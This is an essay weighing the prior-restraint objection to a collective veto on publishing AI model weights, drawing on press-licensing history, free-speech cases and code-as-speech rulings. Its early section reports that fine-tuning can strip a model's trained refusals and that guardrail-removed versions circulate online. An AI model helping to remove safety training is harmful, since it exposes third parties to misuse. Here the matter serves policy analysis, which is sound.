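# Collective approval of model-weight publication and the prior-restraint objection

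## What a veto on publishing model weights is, and the objection to it

A company that has trained a large AI model can keep it on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish the model's weights for anyone to download. Weights are the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture (the design that determines how the numbers combine), let anyone with enough hardware run the model. At present, the company usually decides alone whether to publish them. Some people want a collective veto for powerful models, a rule that nobody may publish the weights until a body acting for everyone exposed to the risk has approved. Liberals and libertarians object that this is a prior restraint, which is a ban or permission requirement that applies before publication, as opposed to a penalty afterwards.

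In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3. Even sceptical observers rated the model "pretty much on par" with the best public models from early that year, as Stout (2026) reports in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. Within days the US and Chinese governments had both signalled that they might restrict such releases, according to Uren (2026) in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

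### What publishing weights changes

A language model's weights are numbers in the long calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets these numbers by running the model through many examples, as the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, explains in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

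Someone who uses a closed model never holds a copy of its weights. They type into an app, or their software sends a request, and the developer's computers return an answer. The developer can filter the request, log it, suspend the account or change the model overnight.

Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own or a rented machine, with no account and no developer watching. NTIA gives health care and finance as fields where that privacy matters, and adds that it also makes misuse harder to monitor. Users can inspect the model's internals, which some safety research requires and an ordinary query service does not allow. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour, at a small fraction of the original cost. People fine-tune models for minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. The same technique can remove a model's trained refusals,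 and a small number of harmful examples can be enough, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese safety group Concordia AI wrote with the model developer Z.AI.

Finally, the stranger can pass the altered model on. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, already hosts thousands of versions with the guardrails deliberately removed. People who can't fine-tune a model themselves can download one of these. The very largest models are harder to abuse this way because running and altering them takes substantial computing power and expertise.

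Models vary in how open they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, data and code are all free to use. Users can sometimes get around a closed model's safeguards with prompts, and some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through a paid service. An open-weight model is also not necessarily open source. Meta, for example, published the weights of its Llama models under a restrictive licence and kept the training code private.

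A veto matters most before the weights become public, because nobody can undo publication. A developer who keeps a model closed can still release it later. Once the weights are out, Hugging Face can delete its copy of a file but not the copies on people's disks. The French company Mistral AI released one model, Mixtral 8x7b, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central host that could be asked to remove it.

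### The case for a collective veto

If a published model helps someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's network, most of the victims will be people who never downloaded it or agreed to its release. The developer alone makes that decision. Özcan and colleagues give the example of gpt-oss. Before publishing it in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. There was some evidence for this conclusion. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of practical know-how relevant to biological weapons, gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, but other open-weight models of the time did about as well. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI both designed the tests and judged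 the results. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues write that without shared standards, each new release is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

Publishing model weights is irreversible, so a wrong guess about a model's risks is permanent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a future model with an expert's skill in virology and argues for independent evaluation before anyone releases such a model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger and colleagues, 2023) had suggested democratic processes to spread influence over release decisions. Even Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal and counts himself "firmly in the open-weights camp", calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restriction in *Responsibility follows control*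 (2026). But few organisations campaign for a veto outright. In August 2026, the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* described most AI safety groups as "quietly neutral", with a few backing policies that would rule out open weights as a side effect.

### Five forms a veto can take

| Form | How it stops a release | State force? |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | The law forbids publishing a covered model without official permission | Yes |
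| Export control | The law treats publication to the world as an export, which needs a government licence | Yes |
| Mandatory testing with power to block | The developer must submit the model, and may not publish one that fails | Yes |
| International agreement | Governments promise one another to hold certain models back | Only through the national laws that carry it out |
| Informal norm | Developers resolve to withhold models above some threshold of danger | No |

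California came close to the first of these in 2024. Its Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extreme hazards or to take precautions against misuse. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Untangling AI Openness* that a developer cannot keep such precautions in place after publishing the weights. The bill would therefore have effectively banned publishing the weights of any model that could not be certified. The governor vetoed the bill.

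Federal officials have used export law to restrict access to AI models. A January 2025 rule covered the weights of some advanced models but exempted published ones. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the responsible bureau's reason, which was that the benefits of free publication "currently outweigh the risks". The bureau moved to drop the whole rule that May. In June 2026, its parent department issued a directive barring foreign nationals from two closed Anthropic models, which Transformer covered in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The directive did not concern published weights.

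MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that testing should be compulsory, and that a review is ineffective unless the government bans the models that fail. MacCarthy would enforce the ban through hosting sites and cloud companies. The Trump administration's review is voluntary and reportedly exempts American open-weight models, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. MacCarthy doubts that the review is really voluntary, since a company that doesn't take part risks export controls. Because an American ban cannot bind developers abroad, MacCarthy also wants an agreement with China, limited to narrow technical dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

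Informal norms against releasing some models already exist. Meta's published safety framework has a risk tier marked "do not release". Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones and propose that developers suspend the release of any model in the red zone. They cite the staged release of the model GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners tried before access was widened. Its full weights were published only after the safety evaluations were complete.

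None of these quite matches the idea of a veto on behalf of everyone exposed. An export bureau answers to only one country, although a published model reaches every country. A developer that follows its own framework is still deciding alone. An international agreement comes closest to including everyone at risk, but it depends on each government to enforce it. The objection has little force against a purely informal norm, because a company that declines to publish its own weights is using the same freedom that the objectors defend, as long as no official backs the norm with a threat.

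### The objection as an argument

Put in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. Publishing model weights exercises a basic liberty.
2. A rule that requires approval first restrains that liberty before anyone has shown any harm.
3. Restraints of this kind are presumptively wrong.
4. The possibility that third parties will misuse the weights does not defeat the presumption.
5. So the veto is unjustified.

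The word "presumptively" in premise 3 means that some prior restraints can be right, but the burden of proof is on whoever wants one. In *Freedom First*, Friedman (2026) sets a demanding version of this burden, requiring those who would restrict freedom to show that the measure is needed, that it goes no further than necessary, and that it will probably not create the concentration of power it was meant to stop.

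The argument also has a gap. Premise 4 rules out one reason for lifting the presumption, misuse by others, but the conclusion follows only if no other reason lifts it. Irreversibility could be such a reason, since punishing a wrongdoer later does not undo the publication of the weights. So could the risk of accidents. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards.

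Critics of the argument reject different parts of it. Those who reject premise 1 are mostly lawyers, who dispute the claim that the liberty in question is free speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, an essay on the California bill, argues that no human writes or can read a model's weights, so a safety rule governs what the weights do and doesn't restrict expression. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also consider whether weights are expression that the First Amendment, the American constitutional guarantee of free speech, protects.

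Premise 2 looks wrong to anyone who thinks that exposing people to a grave danger wrongs them even if the danger never comes about. The phrase "experiment on the public" implies this view. Supporters of testing can object to the premise on different grounds, that if a model guides a tester through making a pathogen, the test has shown the danger before anyone falls ill.

Some critics accept that a veto is a prior restraint and reject premise 3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz uses the term in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, but still favours a formal regime that is hard to abuse and covers only the leading laboratories' biggest models. The Lawfare essay compares safety rules to a ban on open fires in a dry year. Authorities impose the ban before a fire breaks out, and it is lawful even though it temporarily prevents protesters from burning an effigy.

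People worried about catastrophe resist Premise 4. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that publishing a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible, no matter how many other people must act before anyone dies. Buytaert takes a middle position, arguing that fraud and ordinary abuse do not justify blocking a release but that mass-casualty harm can. This would require clear evidence that the release would make such harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but thought one eventually would.

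### Constitutional, moral and practical versions

People make this objection on different grounds. In the constitutional version, the liberty in premise 1 is a legal right under the First Amendment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (2026), likens controls on AI models to the export controls on encryption software that it fought in court in the 1990s. TechFreedom's *AI + 1A* (2026) relies on the public's right to receive information and the developer's right to make editorial choices, such as what data to train on. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, wants courts to apply one of their most demanding tests, and the Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) told NTIA that the amendment limits what government may do about publishing open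 models. Making this argument does not require opposing all regulation, and EFF grants that real cybersecurity risks may eventually justify limited regulation. The argument applies only where American law does, so a developer in Beijing could not use it against a Chinese licensing office.

The moral version of the objection claims a freedom that people have regardless of what their constitution says. *America Should Out-Open China*, from the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, concedes that open models will empower criminals as well as dissidents. It holds that governments should punish bad conduct itself, and that controlling everyone's tools in advance concentrates power, which is the worse danger. Gladstein (2026) argues from human rights work in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*. A dissident who plans a protest with a model on her own laptop avoids sending her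 plans to a closed model's provider, from which a government may obtain them.

The practical version of the objection does not need the first three premises. It holds that a veto would do a lot of harm and prevent little. Stout argues that weights are too easy to copy for a ban to work, that a ban would shield a few American firms from competition, and that policy should focus on the companies that sell access to models, since they can see abuse as it happens. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* attributes American leadership in software to a habit of publishing by default, and NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 open letter from multiple companies, makes a similar argument. NTIA was more cautious in 2024. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act.

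The versions rest on different grounds, so one can fail while another stands. If American courts decide that weights are not speech, the constitutional version fails, but Gladstein's dissident has the same reasons as before. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any scheme that licenses them should carry First Amendment protections either way. The practical version depends most on events. MacCarthy thinks that hosting sites and cloud companies make a ban easier to enforce than its opponents admit, and Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. If they are right, Stout's doubts about enforcement would lose much of their force, but Coin Center would object even more, because a veto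 that works is the kind of control it fears.

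## Prior restraint and why it is treated as worse than later punishment

Premise 3 of the objection, that restraints before publication are presumptively wrong, predates the American constitution and comes from a fight over printing. England's Licensing Act of 1662 required anyone printing a work to first register it with the Stationers' Company, a government monopoly, and obtain a licence from a state or church official. The Act also capped the number of master printers at twenty and let officials search shops and houses, except those of peers, for suspect papers, as the legal scholar Emerson recounts in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955).

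The poet John Milton had attacked an earlier version of this system in *Areopagitica* (1644), a pamphlet he published without a licence. Milton argued that nobody fit to judge books would put up with reading them all day for a living, so the job would go to people who were "ignorant, imperious, and remiss, or basely pecuniary". He did not object to punishing a harmful book once it was out. When the House of Commons let licensing lapse in 1695, it also complained about how the system worked, including the fees, the searches and the limits on trade. The jurist William Blackstone later turned the outcome into a rule that press freedom meant "laying no previous restraints upon publications", and that anyone who published something illegal had to take the consequences.

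The US Supreme Court first struck down a law as a prior restraint in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Minnesota allowed its courts to shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers as a nuisance. A county attorney used this law against a Minneapolis weekly that had accused officials of leaving a gangster's rackets alone, and a state court permanently barred its publishers from issuing any newspaper of that kind. Five of the nine justices called this a prior restraint, even though nobody had to submit copy in advance as under the old licensing systems. Emerson explains that it worked as one because a publisher would clear anything doubtful first with the judge, who could jail the publisher without a jury for breaking a vague order. The majority did allow for exceptional cases, such as a wartime order against publishing the sailing dates of troop ships.

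Forty years later the government tried to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decisions about Vietnam. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the government in a three-paragraph opinion, saying that any prior restraint carries a "heavy presumption" against it and that the government had not overcome it. The best-known test comes from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion. Stewart believed the government was right about some of the documents, but could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) presents this test as the whole Court's standard, but only two justices signed Stewart's opinion, although later judges have applied the test.

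### The reasons for suspicion, tested on weights

The reasons for distrusting prior restraint are mostly about how officials behave when people need their permission. They could therefore apply to model weights even if weights are not speech and the First Amendment does not protect them.

An official who refuses permission stops a work before anyone has shown that it does harm. Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* quotes the Supreme Court's term for this, the "special vice" of suppressing a communication before an adequate finding that the law does not protect it. This worry is weaker for weights than for a pamphlet, whose effect on readers nobody can measure beforehand. Testers can measure whether a model writes working attack code before it is released, though not whether anyone will use it that way. Delay also does harm, and Emerson thought it especially serious for films because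 of the money invested in them. A leading AI model costs far more than most films and may have stronger rivals within months, so a slow approval could do nearly as much damage as a refusal.

Censors also have reasons to be cautious. Emerson wrote that a censor "has a professional interest in finding things to suppress" and hears more from people who want suppression than from the scattered people who would benefit from publication. Reviewers of model weights would face almost the same incentives. Everyone will know who approved a model that helps to cause a disaster, but probably nobody will find out that a refused model would have helped a hospital in a poor country. Governments also have a reason to be lenient, because they want their own companies to win, and the current American review reportedly exempts American open-weight models. So an approval body might be too strict with some developers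 and too lenient with others. Milton's point about staffing also applies, since the people best able to judge a frontier model can usually earn more by building one.

The public cannot easily object to losing something it has never seen. Weights differ from a banned book in this respect, because a developer that may not publish them can still sell access to the model. People can then judge what the model does, but not what outsiders would have made by fine-tuning it. They also cannot easily check the reasons for refusing publication, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon could itself be dangerous. This secrecy makes it easier for an official to hide a bad decision.

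Refusing permission is also easier than prosecuting. A prosecutor has to spend money and staff time, persuade a jury and overcome the presumption of innocence, while a licensing official can reach the same result, in Emerson's words, "by a simple stroke of the pen". If someone publishes anyway, the state needs to prove only that they had no permission, not that the work was harmful. The same would be true of a licence for model weights, unless the law put the burden of justifying a refusal on the officials.

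Emerson was also concerned that licensing puts everything in its field under review, including harmless and routine material, whereas prosecutors look only at cases that someone has complained about. A veto would largely avoid this problem if it covered only the few most capable models each year, but not if it also covered the thousands of modified versions people share.

### The hydrogen bomb article

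The closest American precedent for stopping the publication of dangerous technical information is a 1979 case. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. He had no access to secret documents and found some of the clues in encyclopedias. Morland says in *The Holocaust Bomb* (1999) that one aim was to show that nuclear secrecy was a hoax that kept the public out of the debate on disarmament.

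In February an editor sent the draft to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that much of the article was secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine answered that it would publish unless a court stopped it, and the government sued. Judge Robert Warren suggested that a panel of five mediators try to settle the dispute. The two sides did not agree to this, and on 26 March Warren barred the magazine from publishing the technical passages while the case went on.

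Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement". A country would still need a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized nation avoid some failed approaches and build a bomb sooner. He gave the example of French physicists in the 1930s who overlooked a basic feature of chain reactions, a mistake that no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He also saw no reason why the public needed the construction details to debate nuclear policy.

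Warren decided the matter on a "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, the magazine would lose an important freedom until a later court corrected the error, whereas wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. He also relied on the fact that, unlike in the Pentagon Papers case, Congress had passed a law against disclosing this kind of information.

In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the order, arguing that the secret was already public. Two government reports had mistakenly been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years, and one of them contained all three of the design concepts at issue. Newspapers had also printed guesses about the design. Warren refused, holding that the government's mistake had not legally put the reports in the public domain and that the newspaper articles were too vague to matter.

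In September another Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter about the bomb by a Californian computer programmer. The Justice Department dropped its case the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. *The Progressive* printed Morland's article unaltered, six months late and with $150,000 in legal costs. No higher court ruled on the order, and Mark and Scher point out that it does not bind other courts.

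Supporters of a veto can use much of Warren's reasoning. He found it enough that the article would speed up a dangerous project and that the damage would be permanent, without requiring a complete recipe or proof that anyone would build a bomb. The case for withholding the weights of a model that could help with weapons is similar. In a brief, the Federation of American Scientists told him that similar conflicts might arise over other technologies, and named recombinant DNA.

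Opponents can reply that the order failed and the disaster did not happen. Morland noted more than two decades later that the world still had only five acknowledged thermonuclear powers, the same as in 1979. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who had initially told him that millions would suffer, came to think that publication had made bomb design less glamorous and may have slowed the arms race. This is weak evidence that publication was safe. North Korea has since claimed a hydrogen bomb test, and the materials and industry needed for a bomb were always harder to get than the design. Morland and the editors believed that disarmament depended on controlling materials, not information. Physical barriers would also limit someone who used a model to design a pathogen, since they would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it. Such barriers would offer much less protection against a model that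 carries out cyberattacks, which needs only computers.

The order's failure is also an imperfect guide to weights. Morland could reconstruct the bomb's design from public clues, but nobody can reconstruct a particular model's weights that way, so a developer that guards them well has a better chance of keeping them secret. But a rival can publish an equally capable model of its own, as DeepSeek and Alibaba did within weeks of gpt-oss. After that, an order against the first developer achieves little, as was true of the order against *The Progressive* once the letter appeared.

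### Doubts about the distinction

Some legal scholars think prior restraint does not deserve its special reputation. The most influential is probably John Calvin Jeffries, who argued in *Rethinking Prior Restraint* (1983) that the term lumps together systems in which officials must approve everything in advance and court orders against particular publications, which a judge makes after hearing both sides. Jeffries thought the old suspicion was justified for the first. He saw little reason to treat a court order as a greater threat than a vague criminal law, because the order restricts one publisher while the law can frighten everyone. He also observed that almost all the harm from revealing a state secret comes from its first publication, and punishment afterward is too late to protect the secret.

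Scordato (1989) argued that the usual reasons for separating prior restraints from later penalties are logically incoherent. Rendleman (2019), in *The Defamation Injunction Meets the Prior Restraint Doctrine*, would let a court forbid someone from repeating a statement it has already found defamatory, provided there was notice, a proper hearing and a narrowly worded order.

One reply is that in most American courts, a person who disobeys an injunction cannot defend themselves by showing that it was unconstitutional, although a person who breaks a criminal law can. Another is that delay can make an article worthless even if the publisher eventually wins. Emerson had already granted that harsh punishments, ruthlessly enforced, could suppress more than licensing does, but he thought this unlikely in an open society. Some publishers liked licensing because they knew in advance what they could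 legally publish. Emerson replied that they would be safer, but less would be published, and people willing to risk punishment would lose the chance to publish.

The sceptics' arguments support a veto over publishing weights less than they seem to. A statutory licence for publishing models is the kind of advance approval that Jeffries still distrusted. The court order Rendleman discusses comes after a judge has ruled on the specific statement, whereas a licensing office may rule on a model that nobody outside the company has used. The sceptics' useful contribution is their point about first publication.

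Blackstone's rule assumes that punishment afterwards is a good substitute for permission beforehand, which is true only if punishment can repair the harm or deter the person who would cause it. Libel fits this well because the newspaper can print a correction and a court can order it to pay the victim. If a published model helps someone start an epidemic, no court can recall the weights or bring back the dead, and the developer may not have enough money to compensate the survivors. The person who started the epidemic may be impossible to find, or willing to die. Deterrence could still work on the developer, who has a lot to lose and might hold back a risky model for fear of being sued, but it works badly if the developer doesn't know about the danger or is out of the law's reach.

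The judges who built the American rule made exceptions for harm that later punishment cannot undo, such as the loss of soldiers when their ship is sunk. But Stewart's test requires damage that is direct and immediate as well as irreparable, and weights clearly meet only the last requirement. Someone else has to choose to misuse the model, perhaps months later, and may fail. Warren said that the bomb article met all three requirements, even though a foreign government would have needed years of work to use it. The Supreme Court has never settled whether that was right. If it was, "immediate" is a weak requirement, and weights that could speed up a weapons programme might qualify. If it was wrong, supporters of a veto lose their best precedent.

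### Outside the United States

The American Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that covers most of Latin America, is stricter than American law. Under Article 13, expression "shall not be subject to prior censorship" and can only be penalised afterwards. Even national security and public health can justify only later penalties. The one exception lets states control children's access to public entertainments. In 2001 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Chile had violated the article by banning the film *The Last Temptation of Christ*. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it. In the countries that did, a licensing requirement for publishing weights would be very hard to defend, however strong the evidence of danger, if a court decided that weights were expression.

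In *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights said that the European Convention does not forbid prior restraints as such, but that their dangers "call for the most careful scrutiny". One reason it gave was that news is a "perishable commodity" and may lose all its value after even a short delay. The case concerned orders that had stopped two newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former British intelligence officer. The Court accepted the orders for the first year, when nobody knew exactly what the book would reveal, but rejected them for the period after it came out in the United States, because the information was then public (summarised in Statewatch's *Freedom of expression*). Judges Morenilla and Pekkanen would have rejected the earlier orders as well.

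This approach suits weights better than either an outright ban on prior restraint or Stewart's demand for near certainty. It lets a court consider how serious the danger is, whether the restriction is proportionate and whether anything is left to protect. Weights lose value more slowly than news, so a few weeks of testing would be easier to justify than a few weeks' delay to a newspaper story. The weakness is that much depends on the judges. In *Spycatcher* they upheld a year-long ban on reporting alleged misconduct by the security service, partly because of what an unpublished book might contain.

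### Norms and treaties

Emerson called advance approval by an official the clearest form of prior restraint. Statutory licences and export licences fit that description, as does mandatory testing if an official decides who has passed. A law that only required developers to run a published test, with no official approving the result, would be closer to what he called a legislative restraint, a condition people must meet before they publish. He thought many of the same objections applied to such conditions, often with less force.

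An international agreement binds developers only through national laws, so the prior-restraint objection applies to those laws, and its strength depends on the country. If the agreement covers only government-owned models, there may be no private publisher to restrain.

An informal norm is usually not a prior restraint. When physicists outside Germany stopped publishing some of their work on nuclear fission, no government had ordered them to. One paper they withheld showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. According to a history of nuclear secrecy cited by Mark and Scher, German scientists measured graphite incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

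A norm becomes a restraint when officials put pressure on the people who are meant to follow it. The "heavy presumption" that the Supreme Court applied to the Pentagon Papers came from a 1963 case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, about a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban anything. The commission sent booksellers' suppliers lists of objectionable books and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and the suppliers stopped selling the books. The Court treated this as censorship. An AI safety office that "advised" developers not to publish, while the same government decided who received export licences, would be open to the same charge. So could a government that put pressure on hosting sites and cloud companies. The American Convention goes further here as well, because Article 13 also forbids the abuse of private controls over equipment used to spread information.

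## Whether model weights count as speech

The constitutional version of the objection works only if a ban on publishing model weights restricts somebody's speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that it usually would not. The essay responded to a comment to NTIA led by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group. Their comment warned that courts might find that export controls on weights "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Both sides rely on older cases about computer code, on which several federal appeals courts have disagreed.

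### What the courts have said about code

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it as a paper and as two short programs. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed an export licence. Officials later dropped their claim over the paper, but not over the programs. Under the rules, posting encryption code on the internet usually counted as exporting it. Officials could refuse any licence they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had no deadline once an application reached the President, and no court could review a refusal.

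In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges held that the export rules on encryption software were an unconstitutional prior restraint. They reasoned that people can read source code, the text a programmer writes in a language such as C, and that cryptographers use it to explain ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code also controls a computer. The majority answered that a little "direct functionality" did not remove the protection, because otherwise officials could censor speech as soon as computers obeyed spoken commands. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought that most people who download encryption code want to encrypt their messages, not discuss the code.

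The majority called its ruling narrow and wrote that much software "surely is not" expressive. It gave no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government settled first and let Bernstein publish. The opinion is therefore not binding, although other courts often cite it.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but said that an electronic copy could need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, as musicians use a score that most people cannot read. It sent the case back for a lower court to review the export rules under intermediate scrutiny,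 which allows a restriction if it serves an important public interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary.

A year later, the government's side won under the same test. Eric Corley had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks the copy protection on DVDs, and federal law forbids distributing such tools. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that the First Amendment can protect code, including object code, when programmers use it to communicate with each other, but does not protect the commands that code gives to a computer. The law applied to DeCSS because of what the program made computers do, so the court upheld an order barring Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it.

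The fourth dispute involves Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes computer files for making gun parts and a plastic pistol on a 3D printer. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit declined to let it post the files while it challenged federal export rules. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), the judges left the speech question open and stressed that nobody could recall the files once they were released. The ruling supports giving weight to irreversibility even when the speech question is unsettled, but it decided only whether the company could post the files while the case continued.

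New Jersey then made it a crime to send such files to anyone in the state who lacks a gun manufacturer's licence. Defense Distributed sued again. In February 2026 the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) threw out the claim. The judges agreed that the First Amendment covers some code but held that it does not cover "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use. To tell the difference, a court must look at:

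- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- what the code is for
- what, if anything, it communicates.

Defense Distributed asserted that its files had technical, scientific, artistic and political value but didn't explain how, and it turned down a chance to add details. The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether the gun files are speech or whether New Jersey's law is a prior restraint. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code. That is true of code that people read, but the ruling looks more like a setback for weights, because a publisher must now show how people communicate with them.

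The company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), say in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the circuits disagree about when a judge should consider what code does. In the Sixth Circuit, the First Amendment applies first, so officials must defend their restriction, though they can cite the code's function in doing so. Under the Third Circuit's newer approach, the code's function can keep the First Amendment from applying at all, and a publisher can lose before officials have to produce any evidence. A federal court in Florida adopted the newer approach 15 days after the Third Circuit's ruling. The docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the justices asked New Jersey for a response, which it filed on 25 November. At the start of December they had not yet said whether they would take the case.

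### Instructions or information

Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who was criticising the reasoning in Junger's case. The best way to explain how a new padlock works is to hand someone the padlock and let them take it apart. They learn more from it than from a book, but that does not make the padlock speech. Every object carries information about itself, so if carrying information were enough to make something speech, the First Amendment would cover every object.

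Rozenshtein likens weights to the padlock, since people distribute them so that computers can run the model. They consist of billions of numbers, and even experts don't use them to communicate with one another. Rozenshtein also argues that no person writes them, a point he made with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in the Lawfare essay on the California bill.

Paradis instead distinguishes an AI system's algorithms, which tell the computer what to do, from its weights, which are the data the algorithms work on. A language model's weights represent the text it learned from, and people chose that text. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis thinks the same should apply to a model. A model trained only on transcripts from Fox News would give different answers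 from one trained on its rival MSNBC, and Chinese regulators check training data for this reason. On this view, weights can be expressive even though nobody can read the numbers, just as a compact disc can hold speech in pits that nobody can read.

The comparison with a disc is limited because a disc plays the songs its maker picked, while a model can produce sentences that nobody picked, including ones that contradict each other. Paradis admits that models usually do not convey particular ideas the way a sentence does, but sees nothing in existing law that makes this decisive. The argument from editorial choice is also strongest where there is least reason to veto publication. A developer's decision to train on conservative or liberal newspapers looks like an editor's, but a model's ability to write working attack code looks more like a property of a tool, even though it too depends partly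 on what the developer chose to include.

The Abundance Institute thinks the First Amendment protects using open models as well as publishing them. But publishing a model and using one are different activities, and a person can have a right to one without the other. The institute also calls the line between open and closed models somewhat arbitrary.

### A ten-line program and its weights

This Python program runs a network with only two inputs, which makes it easier to see what there is to read.

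```python
# a and b are the inputs; w is the list of weights
def relu(x):
    return max(0, x)
def network(a, b, w):
    h1 = relu(w[0]*a + w[1]*b + w[2])
    h2 = relu(w[3]*a + w[4]*b + w[5])
    score = w[6]*h1 + w[7]*h2 + w[8]
    if score > 0.5:
        return "on"
    return "off"
```

Here are the weights:

```text
1.62, 1.58, 0.03, 2.31, 2.27, -2.34, 0.61, -0.88, 0.02
```

Someone who knows Python can read the program in a minute. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, replaces anything negative with zero, and repeats similar steps to produce a score. A student could learn from it how a neural network calculates, but not what this network is for.

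The weights determine what the network does, though nobody could see this at a glance. Suppose each input is a light switch at one end of a staircase, with 1 for up and 0 for down. If only the first switch is up, h1 is 1.65, h2 is 0 and the score is about 1.03, so the light is on. If both are up, h1 is 3.23 and h2 is 2.24, but the negative weight on h2, -0.88, cancels most of h1's contribution. The score is about 0.02, so the light is off. The network turns the light on only when exactly one switch is up. If the -0.88 were changed to 0, the light would also come on when both are up.

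The argument over whether weights are instructions or data therefore settles less than it seems to. The nine weights here are data, as Paradis says, because the program does the calculating, but they also control what the machine does, as Rozenshtein says. A patient reader can work out what these nine mean, while the weights of a large model are unreadable by hand because there are so many of them.

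Researchers can use computers to work out part of how a model reaches an answer. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how one of its models named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal step that represented Texas, and when they swapped it for one representing California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. They reported that the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

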